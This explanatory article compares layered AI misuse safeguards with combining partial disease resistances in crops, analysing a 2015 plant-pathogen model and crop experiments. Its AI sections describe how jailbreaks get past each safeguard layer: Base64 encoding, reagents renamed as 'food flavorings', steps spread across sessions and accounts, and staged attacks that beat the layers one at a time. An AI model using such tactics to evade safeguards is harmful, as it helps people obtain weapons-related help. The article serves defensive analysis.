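# Layered jailbreak safeguards and durable crop resistance: do trade-offs between attack traits slow attackers' adaptation?

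## The basic ideas of partial crop resistance and layered AI safeguards

Companies that run large AI models try to stop people from using them to do harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems. No single method does this reliably, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Developers therefore combine several imperfect safeguards, a practice called defence-in-depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* explains that if one layer fails, another can still prevent the harm.

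Attackers learn, though. Someone whose request fails can reword it, see how the system responds, and share what works. Safeguards that stop nearly every attack this month may stop far fewer by next year.

Plant breeders have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. They combine several partial resistances in one crop variety so that pathogens (the fungi, viruses and other organisms that cause disease) take longer to overcome them. A 2015 model by Bourget and colleagues predicts that such a combination lasts longest when a pathogen that recovers one ability loses some of another. Stacked AI safeguards might behave the same way, but nobody appears to have tested the crop model on them. Any conclusion about AI drawn from crops is therefore an inference, and some of these inferences are weaker than others.

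### How crops resist disease

Each plant cell carries inherited defences, but plants cannot learn to recognise a new disease as a mammal's immune system can. Pati, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the underlying complexities in breeding for disease resistance in crop plants*, describe two lines of defence. Receptors on the cell surface detect molecules that many microbes share and trigger a general response. Some pathogens suppress that response by secreting proteins called effectors. A second set of receptors detects the effectors and triggers a faster, stronger response, which often kills the plant's own cells around the infection.

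A major resistance gene is a single plant gene that blocks infection by pathogen strains not adapted to it. Many such genes encode a receptor that recognises one particular pathogen molecule. In the 1940s, Harold Flor studied flax and the rust fungus that attacks it, and found that the plant's gene works only if the pathogen carries a matching gene. The plant no longer recognises a pathogen that has lost or altered that gene. The rice blast fungus has escaped the resistance genes *Pi2* and *Pi9* through such mutations, according to *The Role of Genetic Resistance in Rice Disease Management*.

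Partial resistance, also called quantitative resistance, reduces disease without preventing it. According to Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance*, it can make the pathogen infect less often, take longer to start reproducing, produce fewer spores, or produce them for a shorter time. Each of these measurable abilities is called a pathogen trait.

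Partial resistance usually depends on several genes, and breeders rarely start out knowing which ones. They cross a resistant plant with a susceptible one, measure disease in the offspring, and look for regions of the genome associated with milder disease. Such a region is called a quantitative trait locus (QTL) because it contributes part of a measurable trait, here partial resistance. For example, *Resistance of the Wheat Cultivar ‘Renan’ to Septoria Leaf Blotch* identifies three QTL, each of which explains between 6% and 26% of the variation in resistance to this disease. The mechanism can be quite unlike a receptor. In potato, partial resistance to late blight comes mainly from thickened cell walls.

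### How pathogens adapt

Pathogen populations are large and varied, and mutation keeps producing new variants. In a field of resistant plants, selection increases the share of variants that can cope with the resistance, because they leave more offspring than the rest. These variants may be new mutants, may already exist at low frequency, or may arrive on the wind from elsewhere. Rimbaud and colleagues, who simulate cereal rusts spreading across farmland, divide adaptation into three steps: an adapted mutant appears, it reaches a resistant field and infects a plant, and it establishes itself there firmly enough that it is unlikely to die out. When a pathogen adapts to a major resistance gene, the resistance breaks down, because a pathogen either gets past the gene or does not, while partial resistance tends to erode gradually.

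Major resistance genes often stop working quickly. *Genome Editing in Crop Plant Research* gives the usual time as one to five years and attributes this to how complete the protection is. When a plant eliminates every ordinary strain, a mutant that overcomes the resistance has no competition for the crop. There are exceptions, such as the *Mlo* gene, which has protected European spring barley from powdery mildew since 1979.

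A pathogen strain that adapts to resistant plants often does worse on susceptible ones. This is a trade-off, in which a gain in one trait brings a loss in another. The crop prediction concerns trade-offs between two traits that the plant's defences suppress at the same time. For example, a fungus might be able to infect more leaves only by producing fewer spores on each.

Breeders call several resistance genes or QTL in one variety a pyramid. Partial resistance generally lasts longer than major genes do, and Pilet-Nayel, Moury and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection*, give five possible reasons:

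1. Partial resistance puts only weak selection on the pathogen. Ordinary strains survive too, so an adapted one gains little over them.
2. Different resistances may select in contradictory directions, so that what helps the pathogen against one hurts it against another.
3. Overcoming several QTL takes several mutations, and a pathogen is unlikely to acquire them all.
4. The resistances work by different mechanisms, which are harder to overcome together.
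5. The mechanisms act one after another, at different times in the pathogen's life cycle or in the plant's development.

Only the contradictory selection in the second item needs a trade-off. The argument from several mutations works without one. In their simulations, Rimbaud and colleagues set the chance that a spore acquires a given adaptation at 1 in 10,000, so the chance that it acquires two independent adaptations at once would be 1 in 100 million. The protection is weaker if the first mutation helps a little by itself, because the pathogen can then acquire the two in sequence. A pyramid that outlasts a single gene therefore does not prove that trade-offs slowed the pathogen's adaptation, and the same caution should apply to AI safeguards.

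Pilet-Nayel and colleagues present the five reasons as possible explanations. They also report that fungi and viruses erode partial resistance, both in laboratory experiments and in the field, and that researchers have rarely evaluated how long pyramids of QTL last. Pyramids of major genes can fail when the mutations that defeat them are linked and barely reduce the pathogen's fitness, when a strain that overcomes one of the genes already exists, or when the genes all work in the same way. Breeders also tend to release the same genes singly in other varieties, which lets pathogens overcome them one at a time.

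### One request and the layers it meets

A safeguard layer is one component of an AI system's defence against misuse. An attack trait is a property that a misuse attempt must have to succeed, and it corresponds to a pathogen trait in crops. Developers do not describe their layers in these terms, so the matching of layers to traits below is an inference. The layers are a composite, drawn mostly from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own systems, and their order varies by company.

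Suppose someone wants a model to explain, step by step, how to make a toxic chemical. The prompt may first go through an input check, usually a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. The request has to look innocent to pass. One trick is to write it in an encoding such as Base64, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filters that can read common encodings. Input checks still miss many harmful requests. In tests for *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a classifier labeled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks on the paper's layered defense.

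The next layer is the model's own refusal. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this training as the first line of defence, but one that cannot yet prevent all misuse. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system give help it should refuse. The attack trait at this layer is the ability to make the model comply, perhaps with a cover story or a long conversation that builds up to the request in small steps.

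Some developers also monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. If these suggest harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. An attack must then also avoid activations that the classifiers would flag, and Anthropic considers activations much harder to manipulate than the text of an answer.

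An output check examines the model's answer. OpenAI's monitor does this in two tiers. A fast classifier flags anything on a sensitive topic, and a slower reasoning model decides whether it is allowed. An attacker therefore needs an answer that looks harmless but is still useful. Attackers who tested Anthropic's classifiers managed this by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". This is perhaps the most natural place to look for a trade-off, because the more thoroughly a model disguises its answer, the more detail the answer may lose and the harder it may be to decode. Anthropic responded by replacing its separate input and output checks with one classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, which makes code words easier to spot.

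Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological or similar weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Developers can therefore look for signs of misuse across queries. A stateless classifier evaluates each query alone, while a stateful classifier also considers earlier ones. The trait an attacker needs to evade this monitoring is the ability to stay inconspicuous over a long series of queries. A patient user can split a project into steps that each look acceptable, and OpenAI's threat model includes people who spread the steps over several sessions and accounts. Some of this monitoring runs after the fact, which lets the developer use slower and more powerful classifiers.

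The last layer acts on the account. OpenAI can monitor an account that looks risky more closely, restrict it, suspend it or ban it. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from such users. To get past this layer, an attacker needs continued access, whether through new accounts, stolen ones, or the looser settings that developers grant to vetted researchers.

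Two other attack traits, answer quality and breadth, are not tied to any single layer. The attacker needs good answers, but a jailbreak can make the model worse at its task, a loss called the jailbreak tax. The method also has to carry over from one question to the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, and Anthropic's report ranks universal jailbreaks that keep the model's abilities intact as the most worrying kind. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, two of its four measures are how much capability the attacker gains and how broad that gain is.

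OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers in order to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Breeders have much the same aim when they avoid stacking genes with the same mode of action. Separate training may not decorrelate the safeguards, since two systems trained apart can still miss the same attacks.

### Efficiency and durability

A defence's efficiency is how much it currently reduces disease or successful attacks. Its durability is how long it stays effective as the adversary adapts. Rimbaud and colleagues report that efficiency and durability seem to be uncorrelated in crops, and that the two goals can conflict in severe epidemics.

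The wheat gene *Sr31* scored very well on the first measure. According to *Toward combining qualitative race-specific and quantitative race-nonspecific disease resistance by genomic selection*, breeders used it widely against stem rust until a new race of the fungus, Ug99, overcame it, with severe epidemics in East Africa in 2004. Another stem rust resistance gene, *Sr2*, has a much longer record of almost 50 years, according to *The past, present and future of breeding rust resistant wheat*, though this record is partly due to the major genes it was combined with.

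A filter that blocks the exact wording of every jailbreak in circulation would be an AI safeguard like *Sr31*. Its efficiency would be excellent on its first day, but its durability would be poor because attackers would only have to rephrase their jailbreaks.

The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden result within its budget. This rate depends heavily on the budget. If a defence fails on average once in 100 independent tries, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of getting through. The rate also depends on whether the attack changes. OpenAI runs one test with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and another with adaptive attackers, who change the attack in response to the particular defence. The second test is closer to measuring durability, but it is still a single test, while in practice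 the contest between attackers and defenders goes on for months.

Crop scientists have trouble measuring durability as well. Under the classic definition, a resistance is durable if it remains effective through prolonged, widespread use in conditions that favour the disease, but *Durable Resistance to Crop Pathogens* points out that almost every term in this definition is open to interpretation. Bardin, Ajouz and colleagues (2015), in *Is the efficacy of biological control against plant diseases likely to be...*, write that durability depends on the selection pressure that a control method exerts and on the pathogen's capacity to adapt. AI attackers might differ from pathogens in both respects.

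### Three views of the comparison

On the most hopeful view, stacked safeguards slow attackers down, most of all when evading one layer makes it harder to evade another or to get a useful answer. If this is right, developers should choose layers for the trade-offs they force on attackers and worry less about how each layer scores alone.

A second view is that attackers defeat the layers one at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a staged attack of this kind against a set of safeguards. If a trick that beats the input check still works while the attacker tackles the output check, each new layer adds little more than extra work. Much then depends on whether attackers can tell which layer blocked them, because those who can are able to concentrate on that layer. OpenAI gave its outside testers this feedback, which is more than an ordinary user gets.

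The third view is that the comparison with pathogens is misleading. People can plan their attacks, read about a model's defences and copy solutions from strangers, none of which a fungus can do. They can also give up on a well-defended model and try a weaker one, in which case the strength of the layered safeguards would be a poor measure of how much misuse they prevent.

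## The model that predicts slower adaptation when pathogen traits trade off

The idea that stacked defences last longest when they force trade-offs on the adversary is clearest in a mathematical model of plant disease. In *Sustainable deployment of QTLs conferring quantitative resistance to crops*, Bourget, Chaumont and colleagues (2015) asked how quickly a pathogen adapts when partial resistance weakens one or two of its traits. They wrote that no earlier theoretical or experimental study had shown how the way a pathogen recovers its traits affects the speed of adaptation. They used simulation because experiments on gradual adaptation take years and pathogen populations can vary greatly from year to year.

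### One plant and two pathogen traits

The model follows one partially resistant plant and its lesions, the patches of diseased tissue that the pathogen causes. All lesions are the same size, and each belongs to a strain described by two traits.

The reproduction rate, r, is the number of new lesions that one lesion produces per unit of time. It combines how many spores a lesion makes, the chance that a spore infects, and the latent period, which is the delay before a new infection produces its own spores. The colonizing capacity, K, is the largest number of that strain's lesions that can survive on the plant at once.

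On a susceptible plant, the pathogen reproduces at rate r and can form at most K lesions, its colonizing capacity. Resistance multiplies r by a coefficient β_r and K by a coefficient β_K, each between 0 and 1. In the main simulations, r is 1, K is 1,000, and the coefficient for every trait that the resistance affects starts at 0.2. A plant that weakens both traits therefore has room for about 200 lesions instead of 1,000, and each lesion produces new ones at a fifth of the normal rate.

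Mutations raise or lower the coefficients. As selection pushes them back towards 1, the resistance erodes, and at 1 the plant is no better protected than a susceptible one.

### Birth, mutation and death

A lesion can produce a copy of itself, produce a mutant, or die. Equation 1 of the paper gives the rate of each event:

- Copy: β_r r × (1 − ω)
- Mutant: β_r r × ω
- Death: (β_r r ÷ β_K K) × (S ÷ s − 1)

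Here ω is the probability that a new lesion is a mutant, which Bourget and colleagues fixed at 0.05. The letter s stands for the lesion's β_r + β_K, and S is the sum of s over every lesion on the plant.

Lesions die only from competition with other lesions. If all the lesions are identical, S ÷ s is the number of lesions, so the death rate rises as the plant fills up and matches the birth rate at about β_K K lesions. If the strains differ, a lesion with a high s is less likely to be killed by competition and makes its neighbours more likely to die. A high β_K raises both s and the strain's carrying capacity.

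For every lesion, the program draws a random waiting time for each of the three events. It carries out the event with the shortest waiting time on the whole plant, moves the clock forward and draws again. A mutant's coefficients differ from its parent's by a random amount, up to 0.2 in either direction in most scenarios. The program caps coefficients at 1 and resets any that fall below zero to 0.0001.

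Each run starts with 10 lesions of a single strain and continues until 1.1T, where T is the time when the average coefficient of one weakened trait first reaches 0.9. Bourget and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of parameters and averaged the results.

### Five ways to recover

The paper compares five scenarios, which differ in the traits that resistance weakens and in how mutations change them. From the fastest adaptation to the slowest, they are:

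1. **K alone.** Resistance weakens only colonizing capacity, and mutations change only β_K.
2. **Both traits together.** Each mutation changes β_r and β_K by the same amount.
3. **r alone.** Resistance weakens only reproduction, and mutations change only β_r.
4. **Both traits independently.** Each mutation changes one coefficient and leaves the other as it was.
5. **Both traits with a trade-off.** Each mutation changes one coefficient and moves the other half as far in the opposite direction. A gain of 0.2 in β_r, for example, costs 0.1 in β_K.

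In every scenario, adaptation follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, while there are few lesions to produce mutants, then speeds up as the lesions multiply, and levels off when few helpful mutations remain. With K alone, the slow start is very short and the curve soon becomes almost straight. Bourget and colleagues plot the speeds without giving times in the text, but they write that the slowdown from a trade-off "can be drastic".

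### A worked example

Equation 1 explains much of this order. The figures below come from putting numbers into the equation by hand, not from the paper's simulations.

Suppose a plant weakens both traits to 0.2 and is already full, with 200 identical resident lesions. Each has an s of 0.4, so S is 80. New lesions appear at a rate of 0.2r per resident, and residents die at almost exactly the same rate, so their number holds steady.

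Suppose a mutant appears with both coefficients at 0.4. It produces new lesions at a rate of 0.4r. Its s is 0.8, which brings S to 80.8, so S ÷ s − 1 is 100. Dividing 100 by the mutant's colonizing capacity of 400 gives 0.25, so its death rate is 0.25 × 0.4r, or 0.1r. Its net growth rate is 0.4r − 0.1r, or +0.30r, so the mutant spreads while the resident strains neither grow nor shrink.

The table repeats the calculation for each scenario, with a mutation that doubles one or both coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4. Each pair in brackets lists β_r first and β_K second. Births include the 5% of new lesions that are mutants.

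| Scenario | Residents on a full plant | Mutant | Mutant's net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| K alone | 200 at (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.4) | +0.75r |
| Both together | 200 at (0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4) | +0.30r |
| r alone | 1,000 at (0.2, 1) | (0.4, 1) | +0.20r |
| Both independently | 200 at (0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | +0.13r |
| Trade-off, gain in K | 200 at (0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4) | +0.06r |
| Trade-off, gain in r | 200 at (0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1) | −0.24r |

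The figures for the two scenarios with a single weakened trait use the paper's adjusted death rates, which leave the unchanging trait out of the comparison between lesions. An earlier version with the same title (Bourget, Chaumont and colleagues, 2014) describes no such adjustment and reports the same order, so the ranking probably does not depend on the adjustment.

The mutants' growth rates rank in the same order as the simulated speeds. This is only a rough check, because it looks at one mutation size at one moment, and the speed of adaptation also depends on how often mutants arise and how long the plant takes to fill. Still, it shows why K alone is the fastest case. The pathogen reproduces at its full rate, so each lesion produces mutants five times as often as with β_r at 0.2. The plant also has little room, so a mutant that can live in denser colonies quickly displaces the rest.

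### Why a trade-off slows the pathogen without stopping it

The mutant that trades colonizing capacity for faster reproduction does badly on a full plant. It produces new lesions twice as fast as the residents, but it has room for only 100 lesions on a plant that already carries 200. Its death rate is 0.64r, well above its birth rate of 0.4r.

Other numbers lead to the same result. When a single strain fills the plant, Equation 1 reduces to the condition that a rare mutant spreads only if its β_K × (β_r + β_K) is larger than the residents'. For residents at (0.2, 0.2), this product is 0.08. The mutant at (0.4, 0.1) has 0.05 and dies out, while the mutant at (0.1, 0.4) has 0.20 and spreads. Under the paper's trade-off, every mutation that raises β_r lowers this product, so a strain that trades colonizing capacity for faster reproduction cannot spread on a full plant.

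Such a strain has an advantage earlier, while lesions are few and hardly compete. With only 10 residents on the plant, the mutant at (0.4, 0.1) grows at +0.37r, compared with +0.19r for the residents and +0.10r for the mutant at (0.1, 0.4). It grows faster than the residents until their number reaches about 90. This agrees with the simulations, in which reproduction recovers before colonizing capacity whether the traits are independent or trade off, although reproduction recovers much more slowly with a trade-off.

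The pathogen can still recover both traits, because each mutation lowers one trait by only half as much as it raises the other. Suppose the strain at (0.4, 0.1) spreads early and fills the plant with its maximum of 100 lesions. A second mutation then raises β_K by 0.2 and lowers β_r by 0.1, which produces a strain at (0.3, 0.3). Among those 100 lesions, the new strain grows at +0.22r. The pathogen has taken two mutations to raise both coefficients from 0.2 to 0.3, which would have taken only one in the scenario where both traits recover together.

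If each mutation's gain in one trait had come with an equal loss in the other, the two mutations would have cancelled out. The strength of a trade-off therefore matters as much as its existence, but Bourget and colleagues simulated only a loss half the size of the gain. Their results do not show how much longer the resistance would last with a stronger trade-off, or how little a slight one would help.

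The stopping rule also affects what "slower" means. A run ends soon after one of the weakened traits has nearly recovered, but with a trade-off the other trait may still be far from recovering. The paper's measure of speed could therefore understate how much protection the plant has left.

### When stacking does not make resistance last longer

In the simulations, when both traits recover together, resistance against both is slightly less durable than resistance against reproduction alone. This is the opposite of what one might expect from weakening a second trait, and Bourget and colleagues call it surprising.

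The proposed explanation is competition between strains. A plant that weakens only the pathogen's reproduction still has room for 1,000 lesions, so strains can spread without displacing one another. A plant that weakens both traits has room for only 200, and the crowding strengthens selection for the best-adapted strain.

When resistance weakens reproduction alone, a mutant with β_r at 0.4 grows 0.20r faster than residents at 0.2, whether the plant is nearly empty or full, because crowding raises every lesion's death rate equally. When resistance weakens both traits and they recover together, the mutant's growth advantage is about 0.20r on a nearly empty plant and rises to 0.30r on a full one. That speeds adaptation on the second plant, but the larger population speeds it on the first, since 1,000 lesions produce five times as many mutants as 200 lesions with the same birth rate. These opposing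 effects may be why the overall difference in durability is slight.

A breeder may still want to keep the second resistance. A resistance that only weakens reproduction leaves the pathogen able to cover the plant, and Bourget and colleagues warn that such a resistance soon stops limiting the invasion. The second resistance improves efficiency, but it adds no durability when one mutation can undo both resistances.

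The paper is inconsistent about what would restore that contribution. The abstract says that only antagonistic recovery, in which the traits trade off, would do so, and it recommends resistance against reproduction alone in all other cases. The discussion says that independent recovery would also restore it. The simulations support the discussion, because the pathogen adapted more slowly when the two traits recovered independently than when resistance weakened reproduction alone. Requiring separate mutations is therefore enough to slow the pathogen's adaptation, and a trade-off slows it further.

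Pilet-Nayel and colleagues summarise the model as showing that combined QTL last longer if they affect distinct traits, "especially" when those traits evolve antagonistically. This is close to the original paper's discussion, but it omits the exception, in which distinct traits recover together and the combination lasts no longer.

The practical advice for breeders is to combine QTL that reduce colonizing capacity with QTL that reduce spore production, reduce infection, or lengthen the latent period. Bourget and colleagues suggest looking first for pairs of traits that already seem to trade off.

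### How much weight the model can bear

The model assumes the trade-off and applies it to every mutation in the fifth scenario. Bourget and colleagues describe the resulting slowdown as confirming an intuitive idea. The simulations can show the consequences of a trade-off, but experiments are needed to establish whether two traits have one. They cite work on wheat leaf rust as evidence that both independent and antagonistic evolution occur. *Quantitative resistance can lead to evolutionary changes in traits* cites experimental evidence that lesion size and the number of spores produced per unit area of lesion have separate genetic bases and can evolve separately. Traits like these would fit the independent scenario better than the trade-off.

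The model also leaves out transmission between plants. *Timing of Pathogen Adaptation to a Multicomponent Treatment* (Bourget, Chaumont and Sapoukhina, 2013) simulated pathogens that move between hosts, though for treatments that protect completely until the pathogen has acquired one mutation for each component. Each mutation slowed the pathogen's growth. The more it did so, the later a fully adapted mutant arrived on a treated host, but this effect was weaker when the pathogen moved between hosts more readily. With a single component and rapid movement, the amount by which the mutation slowed growth made almost no difference. This result does not contradict the 2015 model, because the mutations reduced growth in general rather than a second trait that the treatment targets. It does suggest that a trade-off could delay adaptation less across a whole region than on one plant.

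In the 2013 simulations, the pathogen could also overcome a pyramid by multiplying on hosts that received only some of the components, where it could collect mutations one at a time. The fully combined treatment lasted longest when every treated host received all of it. The 2015 model has only one host, so it cannot include these partially protected hosts.

The model also doesn't explicitly include recombination, in which two strains exchange genetic material. Bourget and colleagues argue that their random mutations can partly stand in for it. But recombination could combine a gain in reproduction from one strain with a gain in colonizing capacity from another. The two traits would then recover almost as if they were linked, and the pyramid might lose some of the durability it gains when they recover independently.

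Bourget and colleagues also simplify by treating reproduction as a single trait, r. In *An epi‐evolutionary model for predicting the adaptation of spore‐producing pathogens*, Fabre, Burie and colleagues (2021) modelled fields of susceptible and resistant plants that exchange airborne spores. They compared resistance that lowers the chance of infection with resistance that lowers spore production, both of which fall under r. The strain best adapted to the resistant plants tended to emerge sooner when resistance lowered the chance of infection, yet this resistance always controlled the disease better. The advice to target reproduction may therefore be too coarse, since two ways of doing so can differ in both durability and disease control. Fabre and colleagues weakened one trait at a time, so their results do not test the prediction about pyramids.

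Bourget and colleagues consider the order of the five scenarios robust, and write that raising r or K speeds up adaptation without changing that order. Their detailed tests cover only the scenario in which both traits recover together. There, larger mutations and faster reproduction sped up adaptation, while raising K made little further difference beyond a certain point. The researchers kept the mutation probability at 0.05 throughout and started every weakened trait at 0.2. They also did not compare other formulas for competition, although they acknowledge that the choice could affect the results. For example, a formula that gave fast reproduction less of an advantage over neighbours might change the balance between r and K.

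The paper's limit on mutation size in the trade-off scenario also appears to be missing a square root. Bourget and colleagues wanted mutations to have the same variance in this scenario as in the others, so they let the trait that changes first move further than b, the usual limit of 0.2. The paper gives the new limit as (8/5)b. A uniform random change between −a and a has variance a²/3. In the trade-off scenario, each trait makes a change of this size half the time and otherwise makes a change half as large, with variance a²/12. The average variance is 5a²/24. Setting this equal to b²/3 gives a² = (8/5)b², so the limit should be √(8/5) × b, or about 1.26b.

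A square root sign is probably missing from (8/5)b. If the simulations actually used (8/5)b, mutations in the trade-off scenario had 60% more variance than intended. Larger mutations generally speed up adaptation in this model, so the error would probably have made the trade-off look less effective than it is. It is unlikely to explain why adaptation was slowest in this scenario.

The bigger gap is the lack of data. Bourget and colleagues say that testing even the S-shaped curve would take long-term measurements of how pathogens adapt. Other models offer little support for this prediction. *Models of Plant Resistance Deployment* (Rimbaud, Fabre and colleagues, 2021) catalogues 69 modelling studies, and only one entry describes a pyramid made up entirely of partial resistances facing a pathogen that adapts gradually. That entry's features match this model's. The prediction is therefore best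 treated as a well-specified hypothesis that field trials and laboratory evolution could support or undermine.

### What the model would imply for AI safeguards

Bourget and colleagues suggest that their model could apply wherever individuals gradually adapt to an environment that has reduced their fitness, and they give climate change as an example. Applying it to AI safeguards is a much larger extrapolation, and everything that follows is an inference.

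The model's most useful prediction is about shared recovery, in which one change restores two attack traits. For example, an attacker might find a code that hides both a request from the input check and the answer from the output check. The output check would then not have made the stack last longer, even if it had stopped many earlier attacks. If each check required its own trick, the attacker would have more to discover, so the stack should last longer even without a trade-off. A trade-off should add to the delay.

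Developers could test for a trade-off by taking attacks that people refined against one layer and comparing their success against another layer with that of the unrefined versions. Higher success at the second layer would suggest shared recovery, and lower success would suggest a trade-off. The size of the loss would also matter. In the crop model, the pathogen recovers both traits despite the trade-off because each loss is smaller than the gain. An attacker might make progress in the same way by giving up a little answer quality for a much better disguise. Researchers have begun to measure whether jailbreaks impose losses of this kind.

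The finding that stacking can make resistance slightly less durable probably does not carry over to AI safeguards. It depends on lesions competing for space on a plant, whereas two jailbreaks can work on the same model without displacing each other. If attack traits recover together, the extra layer is more likely to add almost no durability than to make the defence fail sooner. The advantage of reproduction over colonizing capacity at low numbers also has no clear counterpart, because nothing in AI safeguards obviously corresponds to space on a leaf.

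## What field trials, laboratory evolution and landscape models show in crops

A direct test of the trade-off prediction would combine several partial resistances in one variety, expose a pathogen to it for many generations, and measure whether recovering each attack trait weakened another. No published experiment appears to have done all of this. Even simpler tests of how long QTL pyramids last are scarce, as Pilet-Nayel and colleagues noted in 2017. *Durable Management of Plant Viruses*, a more recent review, notes that little information exists on commercial varieties with stacked genes.

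Most experiments on QTL pyramids have measured efficiency instead. In pea, some QTL delay the symptoms of root rot and others slow its spread through the roots. Plants that combined them had later symptoms and slower spread. Rice lines with four QTL against blast were highly resistant in several environments. Even efficiency can be hard to compare. In the potato trial in *Molecular Screening and Field Validation of Potato Germplasm*, nematodes (microscopic worms that feed on roots) did not multiply on plants with a single resistance gene, so adding a second gene could not improve the result.

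### Partial resistance can protect a major gene

The clearest experiments on durability used plants that combine a major gene with partial resistance. One set tested the major gene *Rlm6* in oilseed rape against *Leptosphaeria maculans*, the fungus that causes stem canker. Researchers used recurrent selection, exposing each new crop to a fungal population that had already grown on plants with the gene. The fungus overcame *Rlm6* in three years in plants with little other resistance, compared with eight years in partially resistant plants.

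Five extra years would matter a great deal to a farmer. But the two genetic backgrounds compared may differ in many genes, so the comparison does not show which partial resistances made the difference or how.

In pepper, the gene variant *pvr2³* protects against potato virus Y, but under controlled conditions the virus soon overcame it. The resistance lasted significantly longer in plants that also carried three partial-resistance QTL. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues give three reasons. The virus multiplied less in these plants, which presumably left fewer copies that could mutate. It also needed more mutations to become virulent (able to infect despite the gene), and virulent variants took over the virus population more slowly once they arose.

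None of these mechanisms requires a trade-off, so the pepper and oilseed rape results do not test whether trade-offs between attack traits slow adaptation. They do support layering in general, because they show a weak defence keeping a strong one effective for longer.

An experiment on potato comes a little closer to testing a pyramid of partial resistances. A strong QTL from a wild potato relative makes the potato cyst nematode develop mostly as males, which limits its reproduction. A laboratory nematode population overcame this QTL after eight years of recurrent selection, and how quickly it adapted depended on the plant's other genes. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues take this as a sign that weak QTL could help a strong one last longer.

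Moderate partial resistance looks less promising in simulations. Rimbaud and colleagues modelled cereal rust over 50 seasons in a landscape of about 150 fields, with resistant plants in 80% of them. They set the mutation rate high enough for the rust to overcome a single major gene within a year. Adding partial resistance that halved one pathogen trait barely delayed this. The major gene lasted noticeably longer only when the partial resistance was more than about 80% effective. At 90%, the gene lasted 11 to 31 years on average, depending on which trait the partial resistance weakened.

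Rimbaud and colleagues acknowledge that their result for moderate resistance agrees with an experiment on pepper and nematodes but conflicts with experiments on other crops. Lower mutation rates changed the numbers but not the pattern, so the model's high mutation rate probably does not explain the conflict. A more likely explanation is that the model gives each mutation a fixed probability, so it cannot represent what happened in pepper, where partial resistance itself increased the number of mutations the virus needed.

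### Whether one adaptation defeats two resistances

In the model by Bourget and colleagues, a second resistance added durability only if the pathogen could not recover both weakened traits with the same mutation. In some real pathogens one mutation does restore both traits, and in others it does not.

*Molecular Screening and Field Validation of Potato Germplasm* cites an experimental evolution study by Lechevalier, in which adaptation to different resistance QTL involved different regions of the pathogen's genome. Adapting to one QTL did not help the pathogen against another. This favors pyramiding QTL, because the pathogen would need separate mutations for each. However, the result does not demonstrate a trade-off, which would require the adapted pathogens to do worse against the second QTL than unadapted ones.

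Evidence for opposing selection comes from apple scab, a fungal disease. Researchers infected apple plants with a mixture of strains and tracked each strain's share. Quantitative trait loci (QTL) that work against only certain strains made some strains less common, while broad-spectrum QTL left the balance unchanged. Combining QTL with different targets in one plant might therefore create opposing selection, with one QTL favouring a strain that another holds back. But the experiment measured competition among existing strains, and a new mutant might escape both QTL.

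In France, breeders combined the major resistance genes *Rlm3* and *Rlm7* in the same oilseed rape varieties, and the stem canker fungus adapted rapidly, according to *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg*. A single mutation in one of the fungus's avirulence genes, which encode the molecules that plants recognise, was enough to overcome both resistances. The review recommends finding out how avirulence genes interact before combining the matching resistance genes. It also warns that adding partial resistance to a major gene may not be enough.

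The number of resistance genes in a variety is therefore a poor predictor of its durability unless breeders also know how many separate changes the pathogen would need to overcome them.

### Why a single mutation gains nothing on a pyramid

When a pathogen needs a separate mutation to overcome each major gene in a pyramid, it faces a difficult step in adapting. Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control*, adapted the landscape model to grapevine downy mildew and gave the chance that each strain infects each kind of plant. The table shows these chances relative to an ordinary strain on a susceptible plant. It uses the highest fitness cost they tested, in which each mutation halves the chance of infecting plants that lack the matching resistance gene.

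| Strain | Susceptible plant | Gene 1 only | Gene 2 only | Both genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcomes gene 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcomes gene 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overcomes both | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A strain with only one of the two mutations still cannot infect a pyramided variety, and it does worse than its unmutated relatives on susceptible plants. So where growers plant only susceptible and pyramided varieties, selection works against the single mutant until it acquires the second mutation.

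If the susceptible fields produce 10 billion spores per generation, and each spore has a 1 in 10 million chance of acquiring a given mutation, about 1,000 spores per generation will acquire the mutation that overcomes gene 1, and another 1,000 the mutation that overcomes gene 2. The chance that one spore acquires both at once is 1 in 100 trillion, so this would happen about once in 10,000 generations. The number of spores is only an illustration, but the mutation rate is one of the two that Zaffaroni and colleagues used.

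The pathogen can also acquire the mutations one at a time while living on susceptible plants, but the fitness cost limits this route. If single mutants leave half as many offspring as ordinary strains, their number settles at about 2,000 for each gene, because the existing mutants halve in number each generation while 1,000 new ones arise. With both routes combined, a double mutant would appear about once in 3,000 generations. Without a fitness cost, single mutants would accumulate to about 100,000 for each gene after 100 generations, enough to produce a double mutant about every 50 generations.

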